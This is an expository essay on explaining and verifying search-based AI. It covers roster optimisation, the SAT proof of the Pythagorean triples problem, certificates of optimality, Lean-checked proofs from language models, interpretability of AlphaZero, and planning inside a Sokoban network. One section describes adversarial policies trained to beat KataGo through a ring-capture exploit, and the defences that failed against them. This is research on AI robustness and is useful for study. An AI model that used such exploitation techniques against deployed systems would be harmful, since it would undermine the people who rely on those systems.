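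Several of them also wanted to know how much of the solution space the search had covered. The argument in the robot-arm case was that if the search has explored the space well, one can trust that its local optimum is good. For a roster, the fraction of candidates searched doesn't help, because 10,000 out of 10^152 is effectively zero. A useful measure would have to count kinds of roster, which would raise the same question of grouping as the trajectory networks do.

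None of the five specialists had asked for an analysis of the shape of the solution space, such as how many local optima it has. Stegherr and colleagues think this was because the specialists knew little about such methods. Some became more interested after hearing about these methods but wanted to see an example on their own problem first. As far as Stegherr and colleagues know, nobody has used the available explanation techniques in complex real-world applications of this kind, and they say researchers still have to find out which explanations help an expert on the problem but not on the algorithm.

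*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (2026) provides some workplace evidence, from a system in use at a municipal water utility. One of its practical lessons is to present any staff shortages and the settings applied along with the roster, so that staff can use their own judgement. Another is to produce a reference roster when the solver finds none that satisfies all the rules. Both kinds of information are much simpler than a principal component.

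Tests with users are rare. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025), which includes a user study on an industrial scheduling problem, notes that earlier studies of this type of explanation tended to use hypothetical scenarios and rarely dealt with optimisation. The two roster studies by Fyvie and colleagues report no test with managers or staff. They show that different statistical methods agree to some extent on who is influential, but nobody has yet shown that knowing persons 121, 65, 1 and 60 are influential helps a manager make better decisions about the roster.

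## A computer proof about Pythagorean triples

A genetic algorithm can't show that no acceptable roster exists, but some search programs can settle such questions and produce a certificate with the answer. One very large certificate concerns a question in pure mathematics.

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest (9 + 16 = 25). The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The question stayed open for more than two decades. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed by computer that no such colouring exists. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the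 numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The previous record was a colouring up to 7,664.

The two parts of this result need very different evidence. Given a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers, a computer can check every triple in about a second. For the claim about 7,825, a proof must show that all 2^7825 possible colourings fail, and 2^7825 is a number with 2,356 digits.

### From triples to clauses

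Heule and colleagues used *satisfiability* (SAT) solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver either finds values for the variables that satisfy every clause or reports that no such values exist.

The formula has one variable per number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple gives two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. For the numbers 1 to 7,825, the formula has 18,944 clauses, two for each of 9,472 triples. Going from 7,824 to 7,825 adds only seven triples.

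Heule and colleagues then simplified the formula. If a number appears in only one triple, it can take whichever colour that triple needs, so they deleted the triple. They repeated this until no such triple remained, which left 14,672 clauses. They also fixed 2,520, the number that appears most often, as red. They could do this because swapping the two colours in any valid colouring gives another valid one.

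### How a satisfiability solver searches

Most modern solvers guess, work out the consequences and record what went wrong. Suppose a solver has already guessed that 7, 24, 9 and 16 are red. The triple 7, 24, 25 then forces 25 to be blue. Working out forced values like this is called *propagation*.

The solver makes another guess, or *decision*, that 12 is red. The triple 9, 12, 15 forces 15 to be blue, and the triple 12, 16, 20 forces 20 to be blue. But 15, 20 and 25 also form a triple, and all three are now blue, which is a *conflict*.

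A simple program would undo the last guess and carry on. A modern solver first traces the conflict to 9, 12 and 16 being red and 25 being blue. It then *learns* a clause that forbids this combination. The clause doesn't include 7 or 24, so it also applies in other parts of the search where 25 is blue for some other reason. When the solver goes back, the new clause immediately forces 12 to be blue.

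Occasionally the solver *restarts*, dropping its guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned. It returns "yes" when it has satisfied every clause and "no" when it finds a conflict that doesn't depend on any guess.

Many of these choices are arbitrary, such as which number to colour next, which colour to try first and when to restart. Some solvers make them partly at random, and parallel solvers that exchange clauses also depend on timing. These choices can greatly change the running time. Heule and colleagues timed several methods on five randomly selected parts of the problem. One part took 228 seconds with their tuned settings, 783 seconds with the default ones, and 1,373 seconds with a clause-learning solver used alone.

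Two completed runs of a correct solver always give the same answer on whether a colouring exists, but they may return different colourings. One colouring that Heule and colleagues found for 7,824 left 1,567 numbers free to take either colour, so there are at least 2^1567 valid colourings. When no colouring exists, runs with different seeds or settings can produce different proofs. A run that reaches its time limit before finishing gives no answer.

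### Checking a "no"

A colouring is its own certificate. A "no" needs a separate one, and the learned clauses can supply it.

A small example has two variables, *a* and *b*, and four clauses: (*a* or *b*), (*a* or not *b*), (not *a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*). Suppose the solver guesses that *a* is false. The first clause then forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the solver learns that *a* must be true. But then the third clause forces *b* to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. This second contradiction doesn't depend on a guess, so the clauses have no solution.

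The proof has two lines: the clause "*a*" and the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check the first line, a program assumes that *a* is false, propagates and finds the contradiction. It then adds "*a*" to the list, propagates again and finds the second contradiction. The program never has to guess, and it could check the clause about 9, 12, 16 and 25 in the same way, by assuming the forbidden combination and propagating.

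A solver that guessed *b* first would produce a different proof. If *b* is false, the first clause forces *a* to be true and the third forces it to be false, so the proof's first line would be "*b*". The same program can check either proof without the seed, the settings or the name of the solver that produced it.

### A million cases and 200 terabytes

Heule and colleagues divided the work using a method called cube-and-conquer. One solver tested how much each possible guess would simplify the formula and used the best guesses to split the problem into exactly one million cases. Each case fixed the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. The program split these cases again into billions of smaller ones, which a clause-learning solver solved.

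Heule and colleagues estimated that this would take about 300,000 processor hours with the default settings. They tuned the splitting rule by hand and reduced the total to about 35,000 hours, with 21,900 spent on splitting and 13,200 on solving. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. They call the tuned numbers "magic" constants. Readers can believe the theorem without a justification for these numbers, because a bad choice would have slowed the search but would not have made a false proof pass a correct checker.

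The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. That was still too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that describes the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in about 16,000 more. The proof lets people verify the result without trusting the solver, but the full check takes almost as much computing as the original search.

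### Sources of error that remain

The translation into clauses could be wrong, but Heule and colleagues did it with a program of only 19 lines, which a person can check by reading. If the answer is "no", leaving out a triple does no harm, because when the remaining restrictions already can't all be satisfied, adding another can't make them satisfiable. But if the program included three numbers that are not a Pythagorean triple, the solver might correctly refute the wrong problem. Translating a roster with dozens of rules in ordinary language gives far more opportunities for this kind of mistake.

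The checker could also contain a bug. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a program that had been formally proved correct. The new version of the proof took up 175 terabytes, or 389 terabytes in the more detailed format that the program needed. The program confirmed in 12 minutes that the million cases covered every possibility. Checking the cases took 2,608 processor days, about four times as long as the original check. Using a verified program greatly reduces the risk of an error in the checker, but the result still depends on the clauses correctly describing the triples.

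Hardware faults are also possible, but the two checks used different programs and different versions of the proof, so faults would have had to mask an error in both.

### Certificates for the best answer

A claim that an answer is the best is also a claim that no better answer exists. To show that a roster with a cost of 100 is optimal, a solver has to show that no roster costs less. If it can't, it may still prove a *lower bound*, a cost that no solution can go below.

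Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the search for the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so any improvement would save at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%. In May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. A delivery company would probably have been satisfied with the June bound. The article argues that practical systems should report such bounds with their answers, which seems right, since a manager can then decide whether to keep searching.

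Certificates for these problems often use *pseudo-Boolean* constraints, which are like clauses with arithmetic, such as 3*x* + 2*y* + 2*z* ≥ 4, where each variable is 0 or 1. The weights can represent costs, which are awkward to express in plain clauses. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier uses of such proofs in constraint programming, in simplifying integer programs and in satisfying as many clauses as possible when they can't all be satisfied. The paper extends the method to planning, where a program has to find the sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost.

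An ordinary plan checker can confirm that a plan works and add up its cost. The certificate of Dold and colleagues shows that no plan has a lower cost by describing a set of situations and costs that includes everything the actions can reach. Suppose a robot must go from A to C through B, and each move has a cost of 1. The certificate could be the statement that the robot is at A, or at B with a total cost of at least 1, or at C with a total cost of at least 2. A checker has to confirm that the statement is true at the start, that no move can make it false, and that it rules out reaching C at a cost below 2. Together these prove that a plan with a cost of 2 is optimal, without listing the alternatives.

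Dold and colleagues modified A*, a standard planning algorithm, to produce these certificates with what they call "modest overhead". Their general requirement is weaker. It limits the extra work to polynomial growth, which rules out an exponential increase but could still make a planner several times slower. They conjecture that the method covers a wide range of planning algorithms. Satisfiability competitions already require solvers to produce certificates for their "no" answers, so the practice is more established there than in planning.

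### Checked and unchecked proofs from language models

In 2026, AI companies began to publish large amounts of mathematics produced by language models. Some of it came with proofs in *Lean*, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, can check each step. Lean can express far more mathematics than a list of clauses can, but the work is divided in the same way, with the model searching for a proof and the kernel checking it.

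Without such a check, even a confident claim can be wrong. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. It believed at least five were likely to be correct, but experts found an error in one it had previously been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

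A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two related papers, and that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). We can infer little about the error rate from three withdrawals out of 722, because mathematicians had not had time to read most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

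The 4,000 attempts are also a reason for caution about the informal proofs, since among that many attempts some wrong arguments will look convincing. A valid Lean proof remains valid no matter how many other problems the model failed on.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. A mathematician still has to confirm this for each of ten earlier results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The difference can be small. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis concerns satisfiability problems with up to three conditions per clause, the form that the triples problem takes, and holds that the time needed to solve the hardest of them grows exponentially. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly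 weaker bound than the paper does, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The paper's stronger bound is therefore not machine-checked.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead an independent review of that proof but said their participation should not be taken as certification. Even if the proof is right, it would not make every satisfiability problem easy, because the claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. OpenAI says that practical improvements will need much more research.

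### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians want a proof to show why a theorem is true, and the triples proof explains very little. Heule and colleagues themselves describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. This complaint is older than SAT solvers. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) compares the triples proof with the 1977 proof of the Four Colour Theorem, in which a computer checked a very large number of cases.

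Heule and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit exists for three colours, four colours and so on, but the two-colour proof doesn't explain why its limit exists, so it gives no way to find the others. A shorter proof might have done so, but they don't know whether one exists, and they suggest that huge case-by-case proofs may be the only kind available.

A more extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with the company's language model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers the next day. Mathematicians expect to spend months working out what ideas it contains. An advisory group of mathematicians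 had likewise called the release of the October manuscripts the beginning, not the completion, of human understanding, as ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports.

The main reply is that verification and understanding meet different needs. An engineer who has to show that a controller can never enter a dangerous state needs the claim to be true, and a checked proof is good evidence of that even if nobody can follow it. An elegant argument with a sign error is much worse for this purpose. The reply doesn't help a mathematician who wanted the idea behind the theorem, but it does answer the objection that an unreadable proof can't support assurance.

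A search can also lead to an explanation afterwards. Heule and colleagues looked for numbers that have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824, once 2,520 is red. They found 2,304 of them. In particular, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

The first equation means 7,825 can't be red, and the second means it can't be blue. A schoolchild could follow this explanation, but it depends on the four fixed colours, which only the computer has established.

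Something similar is possible for a roster. If a solver proves that no roster satisfies all of a manager's 200 rules, a checker can record which rules the proof used. There may be only five, and no roster can satisfy even those five together. The manager can show them to the staff and ask which one to relax. But a run with another seed may find a different five that also conflict. Relaxing one rule from the first set might leave the second conflict in place, so the manager has to run the solver again after each change.

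## Programs that play Go and chess by tree search

Go programs examine a tiny sample of the possible continuations and choose the move that looks best. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and there are roughly 10^172 possible positions. To prove that a move is the best, a program would have to deal with every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. No program can do this for a typical move, whereas a satisfiability solver can prove that no valid colouring exists.

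AlphaGo is the most famous program that plays Go or chess by tree search. DeepMind built it, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo and its successors use *Monte Carlo tree search*. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo's search uses two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. According to Google DeepMind, the policy network selects the next move and the value network predicts the winner. For each move in the tree, the program stores the *prior* P, which is the probability the policy network gives the move, the number of visits *n*, and the average result Q of those visits, where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss.

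The search repeats a cycle of four steps, which *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, an online account of the match, sets out. The first is *selection*. The program starts at the root and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + *c* · P · √N / (1 + *n*)

where N is the number of visits to the position so far and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the policy network likes and the search has neglected.

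When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position (*expansion*) and estimates who will win from there (*evaluation*). AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end from that position. The program then goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating each move's average (*backup*). After tens of thousands of cycles, it plays the move at the root with the most visits. A move with two visits may have a high average by luck, but a move usually collects thousands of visits only if its average stays high.

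Suppose *c* = 1 and the root has had 100 visits. Move A has Q = 0.52, P = 0.5 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.52 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.58. Move B has Q = 0.50, P = 0.1 and 5 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.67. The search explores B next, even though A has the better average. If B's average stays at 0.50 and no other move scores higher, the search visits B seven times in a row before returning to A.

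The selection rule is deterministic, but AlphaGo's search also depended on chance in its fast simulated games and on timing, because many processors searched the same tree at once. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) describes how the program used "virtual losses" to stop the processors from all following the same path. When one processor started down a path, the program temporarily recorded several losses there, which made the other processors less likely to choose it. The program replaced these losses with the true result when the processor finished. The path a second processor took therefore depended on exactly when it arrived. Each visit influenced the next selection, so small differences could grow. If two moves finished with 702 and 698 visits, another run could easily reverse their order.

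Training adds randomness of its own. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes chess training in which the program ran 800 simulations per move, added random noise to the priors, and chose each of the first thirty moves at random, favoring moves that the search had visited more often. Without this variety, the program would keep playing much the same games and learn little from them. Because of this randomness, training the program twice produces two different networks.

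### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, although the third or fourth line was conventional at that stage. Commentators called the move beautiful and creative, and Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017). He later said that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that the move had changed his mind.

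According to a Google Arts & Culture page on the match, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose the move. This famous number is a prior. A search can still end up playing a move with such a low prior, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that *c* = 1, a conventional move has a prior of 0.5 and an average of 0.52, and the program assumes a value of 0.50 for any move it hasn't tried. A move with a prior of 0.0001 then gets its first visit after about 50,000 simulations. If the positions that follow it are worth 0.60, almost every later visit goes to the new move, and it overtakes the conventional one in visits after about 100,000 simulations. A program that ran out of time after 90,000 simulations would have played the conventional move.

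The prior, the visit count and the average value together explain how the program chose a move, but they don't give a reason to think the move is good. The prior predicts only how likely the move was to be played. The visit count mostly reflects the average value, which is a prediction that the networks and simulated games produced without any account of what the stone would do on the board. All three numbers could be the same for a brilliant move and for a blunder that the value network misjudged.

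A strong player can learn more about move 37 by following the continuation that the search visited most and working out what the stone achieves in it. This can explain the move, but the explanation comes from the player and still depends on the network's evaluation of the final position. It is simpler to test whether the move was inevitable, by running the same version of AlphaGo many times from the same position, with the same time limit, and counting how often it chooses the move.

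### Looking for reasons inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so its network might have shared nothing with how people think about chess. McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this by looking for human chess concepts in the network.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules for scoring features such as king safety. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and fed them to AlphaZero's network, which processes a position in 20 stages, or layers, each producing 16,384 numbers called *activations*. For each concept and layer, they fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum of a small share of the activations that predicts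 the concept's value, and tested it on positions not used for fitting. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to random targets. If a probe works much better on the activations than on the raw board, the network has probably computed something related to the concept.

Many concepts passed this test. After at least 64,000 training steps, a probe of the network's tenth layer could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Very early in training, it could account for almost none. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any tree search begins. The next section describes a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and does much more of this looking ahead. McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run and found similar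 results, so the concepts were not specific to one run.

Even the probes' mistakes could be informative. Among the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off, 12 had a prediction more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

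A successful probe shows a correlation, which doesn't establish that the network uses the concept to choose moves. The probe may be detecting something else that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that it is difficult to test this by changing one concept at a time, because changing one chess concept can change others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen to eliminate the threat of its capture would put the king in check.

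They also studied only the network, not the tree search. Their method can therefore help explain how AlphaZero assesses a position before searching, but a move like move 37 is interesting because the search changed an initial assessment.

Some evidence suggests that human concepts become less prominent as a network gets closer to its decision. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. An explanation in familiar terms might therefore describe the information the network extracted from a position without showing how it used that information to choose a move.

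In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have, and cited move 37 as an example of such knowledge. They used AlphaZero's tree search as well as its network, looking for patterns of activation that separated the continuations the search selected in a given position from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was teachable, meaning another network could learn it from examples, and new, meaning it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

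The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. Each player first chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations from those positions, and finally chose moves in positions they had not seen. All four did better on the final positions than on the first ones.

The players' improvement is better evidence of a usable explanation than a successful probe, because people applied what they were shown. But four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. Each concept is also a pattern of numbers with some examples, and someone still has to work out what it means in words. The correct answers were AlphaZero's own moves, so if AlphaZero made a systematic error, a grandmaster who learned it would have scored well on the test.

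### A program that beats professionals and loses to a weak opponent

A Go program with the same general design did have a systematic misconception. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could place stones and pass like any other player. During training it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not inspect the network's weights.

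Ordinary self-play teaches a program to beat a copy of itself that is also learning. Wang and colleagues instead kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary to play against it, using only the adversary's moves as training data. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

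The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo's network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

Researchers trained another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, and it exposed a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring in time, and the adversary captured all of it.

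With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to an adversary trained to beat it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary was a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

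For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to be a useful warning. The selection rule may explain why more search helped only partly. If every move appears to win 99% of the time, the averages are all about equal, and the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A saving move with a prior of 0.001 would get about 4 of 4,096 visits, and those visits would also return a value of about 0.99 unless the search reached the capture of the ring.

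After the attack, people could explain the weakness quite well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed only in whether a single stone completed the ring or left it open, and found that a few groups of activations in one layer responded very differently. A probe might have revealed the problem earlier, but only if someone had thought to check whether the network recognized rings.

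### Three attempted defences

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. He and other players later found more such positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new networks. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network that ran 4,096 simulations per move.

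Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudged large rings.

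The table shows how often each program lost to an adversary that the researchers trained specifically against it. All five adversaries used some version of the ring attack.

| Program | Simulations per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
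| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The last result counts against Wu's suggestion, because a network with a different design had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same weaknesses is unlikely to explore positions that would expose them. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

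The December 2023 network also had a new weakness. Another adversary induced it to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, still a superhuman setting, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The defences made attacks harder. A defended program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, and beating a defended program that searched deeply took more computing. Tseng and colleagues believe that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. None of the three defences had stopped newly trained adversaries by May 2024, the date of the latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested.

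### What a tester could have seen

Before the attack, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years to practise against and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. More games against ordinary opponents would have added little evidence, because such opponents, including KataGo itself, rarely steer a game towards a surrounded ring. An opponent who knows about the ring can try to create one in every game, so a situation that is rare in testing may be common in use.

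A rating also hides this kind of weakness because it summarises a player's results in one number, on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones too. Here KataGo beat professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beat KataGo, so no ranking of the players could predict all the results.

It is much easier to prove that KataGo has a weakness than to prove that it has none. Anyone can replay one of the lost games and see the capture, but a tester whose attack fails can't conclude that the program is safe. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the program that had been through the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into that program. The adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. A tester with only that adversary might have recommended the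 higher setting as safe, but the final adversary from the arms race won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 simulations per move.

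## A neural network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Programmers wrote the tree search in AlphaGo and KataGo, so an engineer can at least list the moves it examined. A neural network can also learn to search during training without anyone programming it to. The engineer then has no tree to inspect, only changing numbers inside the network. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to finish.

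### The network and its thinking time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The version that most later research examines has three layers, each holding 32 grids of numbers laid out like the board. For every move, the layers run in order three times, and the numbers carry over to the next move. The researchers gave the network no model of the rules and no procedure for trying out moves in advance.

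After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of test levels with four boxes each. A large network without the repeated layers solved 96%, and an earlier system with a built-in structure for simulating future moves solved 84%.

DRC also solved more levels if it ran for longer before moving. A researcher can show it the opening position several times and ignore the moves it selects. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these *thinking steps* raised the success rate by 4.7%. It also reports that the player often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that the circles mostly gave the network more time to compute. Someone who saw only the network's moves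 would probably have reported the circles as a fault.

Extra time would help a network that searches, but it might also help one that only refines a collection of rules of thumb. To tell which the network was doing, researchers had to examine the numbers inside it.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first tested whether they could read DRC's future moves from its activations. They labelled each square with the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, or "never". A second label recorded the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. The correct labels can be determined only after the level is over. They then fitted linear probes, like those used on AlphaZero, to predict each label from a layer's 32 activations at that square.

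The probes did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. Their predictions also improved during thinking steps, as one would expect if the network was working on a plan.

As with AlphaZero's concepts, the network might not have been using the information that the probes could read. Bush and colleagues therefore built two types of level, one with a short and a long route for a box and the other with a short and a long route for the player. They made 25 levels of each type and used each level in eight orientations. DRC normally chose the short route. As the network ran, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "never" to the numbers stored along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

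Intervening on the third layer worked in 80.6% of the box levels and 98.8% of the player levels, compared with 4.1% and 27.8% for random weights of similar size. The box result is more convincing, because success with random weights in the player levels varied greatly between sets of weights. In the first layer, the box intervention worked only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random weights.

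Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test than hand-built levels with two obvious routes. They used about 24,000 data points from difficult levels and changed one step of the plan at a time. Changing a box's stored direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an intervention as successful if it could produce at least one alternative direction without getting the box obviously stuck. The corresponding figures for the player's direction were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although a probe could predict the player's path fairly well. Someone who relied on that probe to inspect the network would have been using information that had little influence on the next move.

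### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to read the plan. They inspected all 96 grids, or *channels*, and many of them each store moves in a single direction. A high value on a square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. If a box has to go two squares down and then two right, two squares have high values in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to go through the same square in different directions at different times.

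The network plans a path from both ends, the box and the target. Weights that respond to boxes and targets put high values on the squares beside them. Small tables of weights, called *kernels*, then copy each high value to the next square in the same direction. Some kernels extend a path forwards from a box and others extend one backwards from a target, until the two meet. The kernels that add turns are weaker, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.

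Obstacles put negative values into the channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry negative values back along it and erase its last few steps. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target passed a junction, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the path. The other branch at the junction grew and led to the solution.

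To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive. The network's plan then went straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels. It prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses.

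To choose between routes, the network uses competition between the channels for different directions. At each square, these channels reduce one another's values, so a small difference quickly grows until only one direction stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes both stayed active.

In one of the paper's examples, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The tie broke because the "down" channel reinforced itself slightly more than the "right" channel did. A small difference between weights fully explains the process, but there is no explanation of the solution because neither route is better, just as there was no reason to prefer one of two tied rosters.

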